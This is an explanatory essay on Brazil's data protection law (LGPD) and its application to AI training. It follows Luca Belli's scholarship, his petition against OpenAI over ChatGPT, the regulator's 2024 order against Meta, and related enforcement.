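# Luca Belli on Brazil's data protection law and the use of personal data to train AI

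## The data protection law and Belli's 2022 case for using it on AI

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD, from its Portuguese initials) governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. Congress passed it in 2018. According to DataGuidance, a legal research service, the law took effect on 18 September 2020 and its penalties on 1 August 2021. The regulator that enforces it is the ANPD, originally the National Data Protection Authority and now the National Data Protection Agency. The law has no chapter on artificial intelligence. Luca Belli, a legal scholar in Rio de Janeiro, has argued since 2022 that it still applies to AI systems whenever they process personal data, but that weak enforcement keeps it from working.

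Belli is Professor of Digital Governance and Regulation at the law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV). His contributor page at Tech Policy Press lists him as director of the school's Center for Technology and Society and of CyberBRICS, a research project on digital policy in the BRICS countries. He also edits the journal *International Data Privacy Law*.

### How the law works

*Brazilian Data Protection Law (LGPD)* (2024), the English text of the statute issued by the regulator, the ANPD, defines personal data as information about "an identified or identifiable natural person", called the data subject. The controller is the company or body that decides why and how to process the data. Processing covers nearly anything one can do with the data, from collection and copying to evaluation and erasure. The law applies to any company, wherever it is based, that offers services to people in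 Brazil or collects data from people who are in the country at the time. It does not cover anonymized data unless someone could undo the anonymization with reasonable effort.

The law sets stricter rules for sensitive data, which covers racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, health, sex life, genetics, biometrics, and membership of unions or of religious, philosophical or political organizations. Belli's co-author Walter Britto Gaspar points out in *The Personal Data Architecture of Brazil* (2025) that this list is exhaustive.

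Article 6 sets out a general duty of good faith and ten principles. A controller must have a specific purpose and tell people what it is (purpose), process data only in ways compatible with it (adequacy), and use no more data than it needs (necessity). The data must be accurate and up to date. People must be able to consult their data free of charge and get clear information about the processing. The controller must keep the data secure, prevent harm, and not process data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. It must also be able to prove that its precautions work (accountability).

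Every act of processing must have a legal basis as well as follow the principles. Article 7 lists ten bases. Consent is the best known, and others include legal obligations, contracts, research by qualifying bodies and the protection of credit. Legitimate interest matters most to technology companies, because it lets a controller process data without consent as long as the data subject's fundamental rights do not outweigh the controller's interest. Under Article 10, a controller relying on this basis may process only strictly necessary data, must be transparent about it, and may have to give the ANPD a written impact assessment. Article 11 sets out a shorter list of bases for sensitive data, which does not include legitimate interest.

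Data subjects can ask a controller whether it processes their data, see the data, and have errors corrected. They can demand that it erase data that are excessive or unlawfully processed. They can also revoke consent and object to processing without consent if it breaks the law. Each controller must publish the name and contact details of a data protection officer who takes such requests. Someone whose complaint goes unresolved can file a data subject petition with the ANPD.

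Article 20 gives people the right to request a review of decisions that are made solely by automated processing and affect their interests, including decisions that build a consumer or credit profile. On request, the controller must also give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. It may withhold trade secrets, but if it does, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. The legislature had wanted a human to carry out the review, but a presidential veto removed that requirement, as Gaspar recounts, so a company could in principle use another algorithm to review the decision.

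The ANPD can fine a company up to 2 percent of its previous year's revenue in Brazil, with a cap of R$50 million per infraction. The cap applies above R$2.5 billion in Brazilian revenue, so beyond that point the maximum fine is a smaller share of revenue for larger companies. The ANPD can also suspend or prohibit processing, which could hurt a large firm far more, but only after imposing a milder sanction in the same case, such as a fine or an order to block the data.

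### One public post in a training set

Suppose a woman in Recife posts on a public social media page, under her own name, that she has started dialysis and recommends her clinic. A foreign company copies the page along with millions of others to train a language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text.

The copying, known as web scraping, already counts as processing, and the law applies because she was in Brazil when the company collected the data. The ANPD's text of Article 7 lifts the consent requirement for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but every other obligation still applies. The controller must still consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making the data available. She wrote to help other patients, so training a commercial model is a new purpose, which the law allows only if it is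 legitimate and specific and her rights are preserved. The post also concerns her health, and Article 11 has no such exception for sensitive data that people have published. On its wording, the company would need her specific consent or one of a few narrow grounds, none of which seems designed for this situation. If she had recommended a restaurant, the company could at least have argued legitimate interest.

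The necessity principle matters most during training. The company should be able to explain why it needs her name, or her post at all, to teach a model Portuguese. It must also keep records of the processing, secure the data and answer her if she asks where they came from; the law gives it fifteen days for a full statement. Erasing her data is harder at this stage than deleting a page from a database, because a trained model stores what it learned as numerical weights, with no separate record of her to find and remove.

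Then someone asks the finished chatbot about her. If it repeats her diagnosis, it discloses sensitive data. If it wrongly says she has a different disease, the company has a data quality problem, and she has a right to correction. If a lender feeds such output into a scoring system that rejects her loan application without human involvement, Article 20 entitles her to a review and an explanation.

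The regulator's own researchers start from a similar premise in Costa, Cebrian and colleagues (2026), *Generative artificial intelligence*, the English translation of a study first published in Portuguese in November 2024. When it announced the translation, the ANPD said that web scraping may involve processing personal data. The IAPP's *What Brazil's ANPD expects from companies using generative AI*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, reports that the regulator links the whole life cycle of generative AI models, from collection to deletion, to the LGPD. The study is not binding, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Brazil's ANPD Preliminary Study on Generative AI highlights the dual nature* treats it as a sign of how the ANPD may later interpret the law.

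### The 2022 argument

None of this guidance existed when Belli, Gaspar and Curzi (2022) made their case in *AI Regulation in Brazil*. The paper circulated as a preprint, and the final version appeared in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2023. Much of it deals with Brazil's national AI strategy and with the drafting of an AI law, which they found hasty and closed to outside advice. The ANPD, for instance, did not attend a meeting of the strategy's governing committee until the fourth one. The paper's fourth section covers data protection.

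Belli's 2022 case starts from the premise that Brazil did not have to regulate AI from scratch, because the LGPD's principles, rights and obligations already apply when an AI system processes personal data. On this view, the data protection authority should apply them to AI, and legislators should build any AI law around them. Belli made the same point in slides for the Council of Europe, *Good and Bad Practices in AI Regulation*, which put the LGPD's principles and rights under the heading "use what already exists".

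Belli and his co-authors tested Bill 21/2020, the AI bill then before the Senate, against this standard. The deputy Eduardo Bismarck had introduced the bill in February 2020, and the Chamber of Deputies had passed it in September 2021. It had ten articles, compared with 85 in the European Commission's proposed AI Act.

Belli and colleagues first compare how the bill and the LGPD treat discrimination. In CyberBRICS's *Non-official Translation of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Bill, n. 21/2020*, the bill's non-discrimination principle was to "mitigate the possibility" of using AI systems for illicit or abusive discriminatory purposes. The LGPD's principle is the "impossibility" of processing data for such purposes. Belli and colleagues read the LGPD as prohibiting what the later bill would only have asked developers to reduce. The Brazilian internet policy institute IRIS had a similar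 worry. In *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) told the Senate's advisers that regulation should leave no gap, even an implicit one, in AI providers' duty to avoid discriminatory uses.

The bill and the LGPD conflict as written, but a court might have reconciled them. The bill named harmonization with the LGPD among its foundations, so a judge could have kept the full prohibition for personal data and applied the weaker duty to everything else. Another difficulty is that both texts refer to discriminatory *purposes*. The paper's example of a technology prone to bias is facial recognition, but a system that misidentifies Black people more often usually does so without anyone having intended it. It is far from clear whether the LGPD's prohibition covers unintended discrimination.

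The second comparison, on transparency, is stronger. The bill would have given people a right to know the general criteria behind an AI system only where there was "a potential of considerable risk to fundamental rights". (The paper cites this clause as part of Article 6; it stood in Article 5.) Article 20 of the LGPD has no such threshold. If an automated system charges a man more for car insurance, he can demand the criteria under Article 20 because the decision affects his interests. The bill would have required him to argue first that a higher premium puts his fundamental rights at considerable risk, without knowing how the system worked. Belli and colleagues found no clear justification for the restriction. ICNL (2022), an international nonprofit that works on civil society law, also objected that the AI bills then before the Senate contained few transparency requirements, which would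 make violations very hard to detect.

Still, the bill was broader in some respects. It would have required companies to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, whether or not any decision followed. Article 20 applies only to decisions that are *solely* automated, so a company may try to avoid it by having an employee approve the system's output.

The paper compares Article 20 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that served as the LGPD's main model. The European article covers automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Brazilian one covers any automated decision that affects any interest of the data subject, so the authors think that it "can be even more forceful than the European standard". This seems right about which decisions are covered, but the Brazilian remedy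 is weaker. Where the GDPR permits such decisions on the basis of consent or a contract, it guarantees human intervention, which the veto removed from the Brazilian text.

### Who has to prove what

The authors' other major objection was to the bill's liability rule. Unless another law provided otherwise, liability for harm from AI would be "subjective", which in Brazilian law means that it depends on intent or fault. Belli and colleagues write that a victim would have to know that an AI system was involved, show that it had treated her illegally, work out what part the developer had played and whether the developer had complied with the law, and link the developer's conduct to her loss. Few people have the technical training to do this, and the company holds the evidence. The authors call this burden of proof a *probatio diabolica*, a Roman law term for a proof that is impossible to provide.

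They accept that fault-based liability suits some cases, but they want several regimes that vary with the risk of the system, its autonomy, the role of each company and the vulnerability of the user. They also acknowledge that the Chamber softened the rule after public hearings. The final text made companies liable to consumers regardless of fault and had a separate rule for public services. Neither rule covered people such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's screening software.

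For personal data, the LGPD favors victims more than the bill's default rule would have. Under Article 42, a judge may shift the burden of proof to the company when the claim appears true, or when the victim lacks the means to produce the evidence or would find it too onerous. Under Article 43, a company that processed the data escapes liability only by proving that it broke no rule or that the fault lay entirely with someone else. Because the bill deferred to other laws on liability, these provisions might well have still applied if it had passed. That weakens the objection somewhat, but it also supports the paper's broader point that the existing law had better provisions. Gaspar cautions that how to divide liability among the companies in a chain of processing remains an open question under the LGPD, especially for AI.

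### The weakness the authors concede

Belli and colleagues considered the LGPD well suited to AI but acknowledged that it was doing little in practice. Article 20 requires "clear and adequate information" about an automated decision, but nobody had settled what that means for a system that weighs a vast number of variables. A bank could hand over a complete list of ten thousand factors that nobody could use, or a readable sentence about "credit history" that explained almost nothing. The necessity principle was also unclear. Even a well-meaning controller would struggle to tell which data are excessive for an AI system, and in 2022, they wrote, the regulator had given "literally zero regulatory advice on the matter".

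The regulator was not in a position to give much either. The ANPD had started work only in November 2020, had published its first agenda in January 2021, and had many other urgent gaps in the law to fill. Its staff had just grown from 36 to 72 people, most of them on loan from elsewhere in government and new to data protection. Two or three had a technical background. That figure is uncertain because it comes from an informal conversation with ANPD staff at a conference in July 2022, but the conclusion would hardly change even if it were off by a factor of three. The agency had also answered directly to the president's office until 2022, when it gained formal autonomy. The bill would not have created a new AI regulator, so the ANPD would have been responsible for the rules on AI and personal data.

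The LGPD's text shows fairly directly that the law applies to AI, but it protects people only if the regulator, the ANPD, can turn phrases like "clear and adequate" into requirements specific enough to enforce. Progress on this was slow. In 2025, Gaspar still described the details of Article 20 as undetermined and the ANPD's budget as exposed to cuts. When the ANPD consulted the public on AI, the first of its fifteen questions was how to reconcile the training of AI systems with the necessity principle (ANPD, 2026).

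Bill 21/2020 never became law. In 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists to improve the AI bills. The commission wrote its own draft, much of which went into a new bill, 2338/2023, according to a Senate committee report. The Senado Federal's legislative record, *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*, shows that on 10 December 2024 the Senate approved a version of the new bill and archived the old one as moot. The new bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where, according to a law firm's note in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence*, it came before a special committee led by Luisa Canziani, who had been rapporteur for bill 21/2020.

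## The 2023 petition against OpenAI over ChatGPT

In May 2023 Belli published an article arguing that OpenAI's ChatGPT violated the LGPD, and the article led to a petition against OpenAI at the ANPD. He was trying to get the ANPD to do what his 2022 paper had argued it could already do. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* (2023), a note by the law firm BMA Advogados, lists four suspected violations: OpenAI gave people inadequate information, had no legal basis for processing their data, failed to respect their rights and had not appointed a data protection officer.

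ChatGPT was one of the most prominent test cases Belli could have chosen, since it had gained 100 million active users within two months of its launch.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. *Autoridades de proteção de dados investigam o ChatGPT* (Palhares and Villela, 2023) reports that the Garante issued the order urgently, without a full investigation. Its grounds included a lack of information for the people concerned and the lack of an adequate legal basis for training, both of which Belli also alleges. A day later, the lawyer Etienne Wery objected that the order was rushed, thinly reasoned and ignored the fundamental questions about AI and European data protection law (*ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, 2023). In response to the order, OpenAI had by 28 April published more information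 about its processing, given users ways to object and to have data deleted, and added age checks, and the Garante revised the order. The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI said it would appeal.

### Petitions and complaints

People can bring a company to the ANPD's attention through a data subject petition or a complaint, and the ANPD opened a new web page for both on 24 April 2023, shortly before Belli's article. Palhares and Villela (2023), in *ANPD divulga página para envio de denúncias e petições de titulares*, stress that data subjects can file a petition only when the controller has not met or has not answered their request to exercise a right. Anyone can file a complaint about a suspected violation of the law, even if they have not contacted the company and are not personally affected.

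If the woman in Recife asks OpenAI for a copy of her data and gets no reply, she can file a petition. A journalist who merely notices that OpenAI's website names no data protection officer can file a complaint.

If Belli's filing was a data subject petition in this sense, he must have approached OpenAI first. BMA Advogados do not describe what he asked for or whether the company answered, though the strength of his case depends heavily on both. A company that ignores a simple request for a copy of someone's data has little defense, but the dispute is much harder to resolve if the company answers and refuses to retrain its model.

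Of the four allegations, only the disregard of data subjects' rights clearly belongs in a petition. The others concern everyone whose data OpenAI processes, so they would fit better in a complaint. The ANPD could still have examined them, because it can open cases on its own initiative.

### The allegations and OpenAI's possible replies

OpenAI has given no publicly known answer to Belli's allegations. The closest thing to one is the changes it made for the Garante, but those concerned Italy. The other replies considered here are arguments OpenAI could have made. It could hardly have denied that the LGPD applied to it, since it offered ChatGPT to people in Brazil.

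**Inadequate information.** The LGPD entitles people to clear information about who is processing their data, for what purpose and for how long. ChatGPT's users could at least read a privacy policy, but people whose posts OpenAI had scraped might never have visited its website or known they had a reason to.

OpenAI's best reply is that it could not write to everyone who appears in a training set, and that the LGPD does not require it to. The law requires a controller to make the information available, which a public web page can do. This seems right, but the page would still have to explain what kinds of data OpenAI collects, where they come from and what it does with them. OpenAI took less than a month to provide more information for the Garante, which suggests that it could have done so all along. Belli's article came out after those changes. If they also applied in Brazil, this allegation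 was weaker in May than it would have been in March. If OpenAI made them only for Europeans, they instead support Belli, because they show what information Brazilians were not getting.

**No legal basis.** OpenAI would most naturally rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on public web pages. It could argue that a useful general-purpose model needs a great deal of text, that each person contributes very little of it, and that getting consent from millions of strangers is impossible.

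This argument is a serious one for ordinary data. The ANPD would have had to weigh OpenAI's interest against people's rights, and reasonable regulators could disagree about the result. According to BMA Advogados, no data protection authority had taken a definitive position on ChatGPT's processing by October 2023. European authorities had set up a joint task force in April to share information.

The argument fails for sensitive data such as the dialysis post, and a scraper that copies millions of pages will inevitably collect some. OpenAI could say it did not want this material and tried to filter it out. That would count in its favor when the ANPD set a penalty, but the law has no exception for sensitive data that a company collects by accident. Read strictly, the law would make almost any large-scale scraping unlawful in Brazil, which may be one reason for a regulator to hesitate before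 ruling on it.

**Disregard of data subjects' rights**

OpenAI could correctly reply that a trained model has no file on Luca Belli that the company could open, correct or delete. But it can search the text it collected for training, as well as account records and stored conversations. It can also block certain outputs about a person without changing the model's weights. The technical difficulty therefore excuses OpenAI from fulfilling some requests, chiefly complete erasure from a trained model, but not from answering them.

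In August 2023 a Polish researcher made much the same allegation under a similar law. He complained to his country's authority that OpenAI systematically disregarded data subjects' requests and broke its transparency obligations. His complaint makes it less likely that OpenAI simply made a one-off mistake in handling Belli's request, though it doesn't prove either of them right.

**No data protection officer.** OpenAI could have pointed out that the rules on these officers were unfinished. The law firm TozziniFreire noted in a newsletter that the ANPD had not yet issued supplementary rules on the officer's duties. In a technical note on the draft rules, the ANPD (2023) wrote that they would also cover exemptions, based on an organization's type, size and volume of data processing.

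This reply is weak because the statute itself imposes the duty, and the missing rules concerned its details. It is also hard to imagine an exemption based on size or volume that would cover a company with 100 million users.

The missing data protection officer was probably the least harmful of the four alleged violations, but it was the easiest to check. The ANPD could look for a name on OpenAI's website and, if it found none, write to ask for one, without having to understand how a language model works or settle how legitimate interest applies to scraping. Belli later examined ChatGPT's compliance more systematically in *IA Generativa e LGPD* (Belli, Kremer and colleagues, 2025), an audit that also covered six other AI services.

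### What the ANPD did with the petition

In the summer of 2023, Brazilian media reported that the ANPD had begun investigating the complaints against OpenAI. BMA Advogados found no official mention of an investigation on the regulator's website. The explanation is in the ANPD's *Reportagem sobre fiscalização chat GPT* (2023), an email its press office sent on 31 July to Ethel Rudnitzki, a reporter at the fact-checking organization Aos Fatos.

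The ANPD wrote that it had received two requests about ChatGPT and was monitoring both. One was a data subject petition about a right that the controller had not adequately respected, and the other was a complaint about a possible data leak. The ANPD also had an open case, which it had started after press reports of a personal data leak rather than in response to either request.

The petition in the email fits Belli's, although the ANPD did not name the petitioner.

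The press was right that a case was open, but it was not an investigation of Belli's allegations, which were much broader. The ANPD wanted to establish how far the leak extended and how Article 48 applied. That article requires a controller to notify the regulator and the people affected when a security incident may cause them significant risk or harm. The ANPD could answer both questions without considering whether OpenAI was allowed to train a model on Brazilians' data.

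The ANPD described monitoring as the stage before any inspection. Staff receive petitions and complaints, analyze documents and follow how a platform develops. If they find reason to, they can move to an inspection, in which they gather evidence and may propose penalties. A sanctioning stage can follow, ending in a final decision. In July 2023 the petition was still at the beginning of this process, and the ANPD gave no date for deciding whether to go further.

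Rudnitzki also asked whether the ANPD's work on ChatGPT was connected to its bid to become Brazil's AI regulator under bill 2338/2023. The ANPD replied that ChatGPT's use of personal data brought it within the agency's existing powers to consider petitions and assess whether the processing was lawful. This reply more or less matched Belli's premise that the LGPD applied to ChatGPT, but by mid-2023 the ANPD had still not opened an inspection into whether OpenAI complied with the law.

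In the ANPD's defense, it received more petitions than an agency of its size could open cases for. In figures prepared for the Chamber of Deputies, the ANPD (2023) counted 2,645 petitions and complaints between January 2021 and September 2023, and 13 inspections under way. These numbers do not give a success rate, because one inspection can cover many requests and the ANPD may have resolved others without an inspection. It had also received 768 notices of security incidents since its creation, and it put off the less urgent ones for lack of resources. Generative AI was new to nearly every regulator, and the ANPD was trying to learn about it. The study by Costa and colleagues began as an internal ANPD paper in 2023.

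Limited resources justify choosing cases carefully, but they are a less convincing reason to leave this one at the monitoring stage. ChatGPT could affect many Brazilians, and checking whether OpenAI had a data protection officer would have taken little work. The Garante had shown that a regulator could demand basic improvements first and settle the hard legal questions later.

No outcome of the petition is publicly known. The ANPD may have closed it, merged it into other work or kept monitoring it, and each possibility has different implications. A reasoned dismissal, for example, would at least have shown companies how the regulator interprets the law.

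A book chapter on Brazilian AI regulation, written in early 2025, uses ChatGPT as its case study. According to the abstract, it discusses why ChatGPT "can be considered to be in breach" of the LGPD and why data protection enforcement in Brazil is "still embryonic and barely effective". The abstract circulates without an author's name, and although the argument is very close to Belli's, that is not enough to attribute it to him. The claim that ChatGPT breaks the law is a scholar's legal opinion, which OpenAI could contest on the grounds described above. The claim about enforcement is easier to support because of what the ANPD itself wrote in July 2023.

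### The prosecutors' recommendation of 2025

The next known challenge to ChatGPT under the LGPD came from the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF), which can bring lawsuits on the public's behalf. On 14 May 2025 it sent OpenAI a formal recommendation about false information. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, summarizes the recommendation.

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. If a user asks about a little-known lawyer, it may produce a plausible biography that includes a conviction she never had. The prosecutors argued that ChatGPT's general disclaimers did not protect people against such falsehoods. They asked OpenAI to warn users explicitly whenever a response contained information that the model had generated rather than taken from a verified source. OpenAI had 15 days to comply or explain why it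 would not.

In BMA Advogados' summary, the four allegations in Belli's case were mostly about how OpenAI collected data and dealt with the people concerned. The MPF focused on ChatGPT's answers. It argued that false information could breach the LGPD's rules on accuracy, transparency, security and prevention of harm. It also argued that legitimate interest could not justify the unchecked spread of invented personal details that might ruin someone's reputation.

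OpenAI could answer that its interest is in running a useful service, not in spreading falsehoods, and that errors are an unwanted by-product. The question would then be whether it takes reasonable precautions, given how often the errors occur and how much damage they do. This is a better reply than claiming that an invented conviction is not personal data because it isn't true. In a January 2026 technical note on the chatbot Grok, the ANPD treated AI-generated content as personal data whenever it refers to a person, directly or indirectly, which leaves little room for that claim. *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale*, an Italian paper on the Garante's order, likewise treats a model's errors as a threat to the identity of the people the model describes, to be balanced against freedom of expression and of enterprise.

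The MPF's proposed remedy is less persuasive than its diagnosis. A language model generates all of its text, including the true parts, so a warning on everything ChatGPT had not taken from a verified source would appear on a large share of responses. Users would soon ignore it, as they ignore the current disclaimers. It would probably work better to warn users only when ChatGPT makes a damaging claim about a named person and has no source for it.

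Digital Policy Alert lists no response from OpenAI, and none is publicly known. A recommendation from the MPF is not binding, although prosecutors can go to court if a company ignores one. OpenAI does file detailed documents with Brazilian authorities in other settings. In August 2026, it sent the country's electoral court its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan of more than 70 pages with a section on personal data.

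## The regulator's 2024 order against Meta

In July 2023 the ANPD was still only monitoring ChatGPT. A year later it ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. The order came six days after Meta's new privacy policy took effect.

Meta had announced the change on 22 May 2024. According to The Brazilian Report's *Meta stop mining Brazilians data for AI* (2024), the company wrote on its Brazilian blog that some of its generative AI features might use what people had shared publicly, including posts, photos and captions. On 26 June, the day the policy took effect, the consumer group Idec (2024) complained to the competition authority, the federal consumer protection office and the ANPD. Idec objected that Meta would train AI on users' public data indefinitely, without a specific purpose or consent. When Idec later asked to join the case,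 it argued that its complaint had led to the order, according to a technical note by the ANPD (2025). The complaint may have helped, but about a week before receiving it, the ANPD had promised to act.

### The order of 2 July

The ANPD issued a preventive measure, an urgent and provisional order that it can give before deciding whether a company broke the law. Meta had to stop using personal data to train generative AI in Brazil at once or pay R$50,000 (about US$8,800) for each day it failed to comply. BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil* reports that the order covered all of Meta's products and extended to people without Meta accounts.

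The fine was small. Defying the order for a full year would have cost Meta about R$18 million, or eighteen centavos for each of its 102 million active Facebook users in Brazil. Meta probably worried more about its reputation and the heavier penalties that could follow.

The ANPD's board adopted the reasoning of director Miriam Wimmer, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out in detail. Her main objection was to Meta's use of legitimate interest as its legal basis. Legitimate interest does not cover sensitive data, and posts, photos and videos can reveal someone's politics, religion or sexuality.

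Wimmer also thought Meta's argument might fail for ordinary data. Article 10 of the LGPD requires a controller that relies on legitimate interest to respect people's legitimate expectations. Brazilians had mostly used Meta's platforms to keep in touch with family and friends, and some of their posts were years old. A couple who shared their wedding photos in 2012 could not have expected the photos to be used to train an AI model.

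This argument is stronger for old posts than for new ones. Once Meta has clearly told a user that it trains on public posts, she can expect it to use whatever she posts publicly after that. The notice cannot change what she expected when she posted something in 2012. She can opt out if she sees the notice, but someone who abandoned an account years ago will probably never see it.

Meta had also told Brazilians very little. It notified users in the European Union by email and in its apps, while Brazilians could learn of the change only by visiting its privacy policy page. People without accounts, who may appear in their friends' photos, had even less reason to look there. Meta had little excuse, since it had already written the notices for Europe. In *O caso ANPD v. Meta*, the legal scholars Lima and Augustini argue that developers must follow the LGPD's principles from the moment they conceive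 a generative AI system, which would include telling people about it.

Users who did hear of the change had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form, according to the law firm Azevedo Sette's *AI and Personal Data* and the ANPD's inspectors. The ANPD had already recommended in 2021 that Meta bring its privacy policy into line with the LGPD.

The last ground was children's data. The LGPD allows a company to rely on legitimate interest to process children's data, but the processing must be in the children's best interest, and the company must document how it weighed that interest against its own. In its policy, Meta did not explain how AI training would benefit children or include any measures to reduce the risks to them. It is hard to see what benefit Meta could have described, since a thirteen-year-old gains almost nothing from having her photos in a training set.

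### Meta's case and the refusal of 10 July

Meta called the order a "setback for innovation" that would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians. Rede Onda Digital's *Governo proíbe Meta usar dados brasileiros treinar inteligência artificial* reports that Meta said its approach complied with Brazilian law. According to VCPost's *Brazil Orders Meta to Cease Using Personal Data for AI Training* (2024), Meta also pointed out that people could opt out and warned that the order would harm competition.

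Meta's legal argument had some merit, since the LGPD does not rule out legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and the ANPD had not yet published its study of generative AI. Brazilians could also opt out, unlike users in the United States and Australia, where Meta had been training on public posts since 2023, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Data protection authorities stand up to big tech* (2024), an analysis written with the Brazilian research and advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil.

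The point about innovation is weaker, because most of what the ANPD objected to had little to do with it. Sending an email to users does not slow down research. A suspension is a real setback, especially if competitors keep training, but Meta could resume later, while a person whose posts have gone into a model cannot easily get them out. The European privacy group noyb made this argument about irreversibility in its complaints against Meta, and it seems to me the best justification for stopping first and investigating afterwards.

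Meta asked the ANPD to lift the suspension or at least extend the deadline. On 10 July the board refused to lift it, following a vote by another director, Joacil Rael. Meta had proposed ways to reduce the risks, but gave no dates for them and no evidence that any were in place. The board did give Meta more time to certify that it had stopped training on Brazilians' data, accepting that it was "technically unfeasible" to confirm this within the original five working days. The decision does not explain why. If Meta itself needed more than a week to establish this, an outside regulator would find it very hard to check.

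Meta also suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil that month, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024).

### Training resumes

On 30 August the ANPD approved Meta's compliance plan and let it resume training on adults' data. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the new processing began. It also agreed to rewrite its privacy notice and banners, and to give users and non-users a link to an opt-out form that took fewer clicks to reach. It could not use data from the accounts of under-18s, although it planned to keep arguing the point with the ANPD. The notices started going out in September.

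These changes dealt fairly well with the complaints about information and opting out. The ANPD left the harder questions for the main inspection, above all whether legitimate interest can justify AI training under the LGPD.

It is also unclear whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' public posts before the suspension and, if so, what would happen to those data. The decision contains no details of how Meta would keep children's data out of the training data. Excluding the accounts of under-18s would not exclude children who appear in their parents' public photos or who registered as adults.

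### Sensitive data in public posts

The August decision is hardest to defend on sensitive data. The ANPD's reasoning in July implies that Meta had no legal basis for at least part of its training set, and the published terms of the compliance plan do not change this. An opt-out is not consent, because Meta can still use the data of people who never see the notice.

Meta instead promised to pseudonymize data in the pre-training phase, when a model learns from the bulk of its text and images, and to guard against attempts to re-identify people. Pseudonymizing data means replacing identifying details with a code, for example, and keeping the key separately. The woman in Recife who posted about her dialysis might become "Person 4821". Anyone with the key can reverse this, so the data are still personal data, an objection the Forum on Information and Democracy raises. Because her post is public,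 someone without the key might also find her page by pasting her sentence into a search engine.

Pseudonymization still makes the processing less dangerous, because a model trained on data that never links a person's name to their diagnosis is much less likely to reveal that diagnosis when someone asks about them. But it doesn't give Meta a legal basis for the processing.

Meta's best legal argument probably concerns what counts as sensitive data. Article 11 also covers processing that reveals sensitive data and may harm the person. Meta could argue that a photo of a man outside a church is not information about his religion, that training does not try to infer his religion, and that harm is unlikely once his name is removed. This argument might work for the photo, but it does not work for the dialysis post, in which the woman states her condition outright.

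The ANPD's decision makes more sense as an interim one. A preventive measure is meant to avert serious harm that would be hard to undo, and the ANPD could reasonably conclude that the safeguards had reduced that risk, even though it had not decided whether the training was lawful. But Meta can train several models while the inspection continues. If the ANPD eventually finds that Meta had no legal basis, the data will already have shaped those models.

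### The confidential documents

Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024) praised the July order on the day the ANPD announced it. The group was more critical of the August decision. Meta's compliance plan was confidential, as was its legitimate interest assessment, the document in which a company weighs its own interest against people's rights, so outsiders could not check how Meta had answered the ANPD's objections. The ANPD required public versions of this assessment and of Meta's data protection impact assessment, but gave Meta until 11 September, twelve days after the decision, to provide them.

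The group also doubted that the new opt-out was much of an improvement. It took fewer clicks, but users could still miss it because the link in Meta's notices was plain text, with no button or other feature to draw attention to it.

Bruno Bioni, the group's founder and director, welcomed how quickly Meta had adopted the ANPD's recommendations, which he saw as a sign of "dynamic enforcement" through dialogue. But he called the secrecy "highly problematic" because outsiders could not understand why the ANPD found the changes satisfactory.

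The ANPD has a legal duty to protect trade secrets, and a compliance plan may well describe how Meta builds its models. But a legitimate interest assessment should consist mostly of legal reasoning, and the ANPD could have published a redacted version before it decided. This would also have helped other companies, which know that Meta's safeguards were enough for the ANPD in August 2024 but don't know which ones mattered or how much.

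### The inspection since 2024

No final decision in the Meta case is publicly known. The ANPD consulted the public on AI from November 2024 to January 2025. Its *Nota Técnica 12* (2026) lists a block of questions on legal bases, the issue the ANPD had left open in August 2024.

Idec and Instituto Alana, a children's rights organization, asked to take part in the inspection. Their requests led the ANPD to draw up general rules for outside groups in March 2025. A group that has filed a complaint may also contribute to the resulting case, normally with a single submission within 40 working days of its admission. Groups like Idec can therefore supply evidence and legal arguments, but they can see only the public documents, so they cannot test the confidential material on which the ANPD relied.

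*3º Relatório de Ciclo de Monitoramento* (Mendes, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025), the ANPD's monitoring report for the two years to June 2025, lists the case among 35 inspections opened in that period. It counts stopping the use of children's data for AI training among the results. It also records only 20 admissible data subject petitions against Facebook's Brazilian company. With so few petitions, the ANPD would probably have taken much longer to stop Meta if it had waited for users to complain.

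In November 2026, the Brazilian courts barred Meta from training AI on press content, according to Observador's *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA* (2026). That case is separate from the ANPD's inspection.

### What the case implies for Belli's argument

Belli does not appear to have commented publicly on the Meta case, so any link between it and his published argument is an inference. The case supports his premise that Brazil did not need an AI law to regulate AI, because the ANPD stopped Meta with rules on legal bases, transparency, individual rights and children already in the LGPD.

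The order is also some evidence against the view that enforcement is too weak to matter, since a small agency got one of the world's largest companies to change its practices within two months. But the ANPD was in a better position here than with OpenAI, because Meta had announced its plans in advance and the ANPD could directly compare how Meta treated Brazilians and Europeans.

In 2022, Belli and his co-authors complained that nobody had explained what the necessity principle requires of an AI system, and a similar question remains unresolved. The July order cited necessity, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy, but the principle was not among the four main issues in the compliance plan. The public still does not know how many posts the ANPD thinks Meta needs to train its AI.

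### X and Grok

The ANPD has been inspecting X, formerly Twitter, since July 2024 over its use of personal data to train the chatbot Grok. Ferreira (2024) reports in *Data protection* that X announced a privacy policy in October that would let it train AI on users' posts from 15 November, and that the ANPD decided to summon the company's representatives. X had answered the ANPD's requests for information up to that point.

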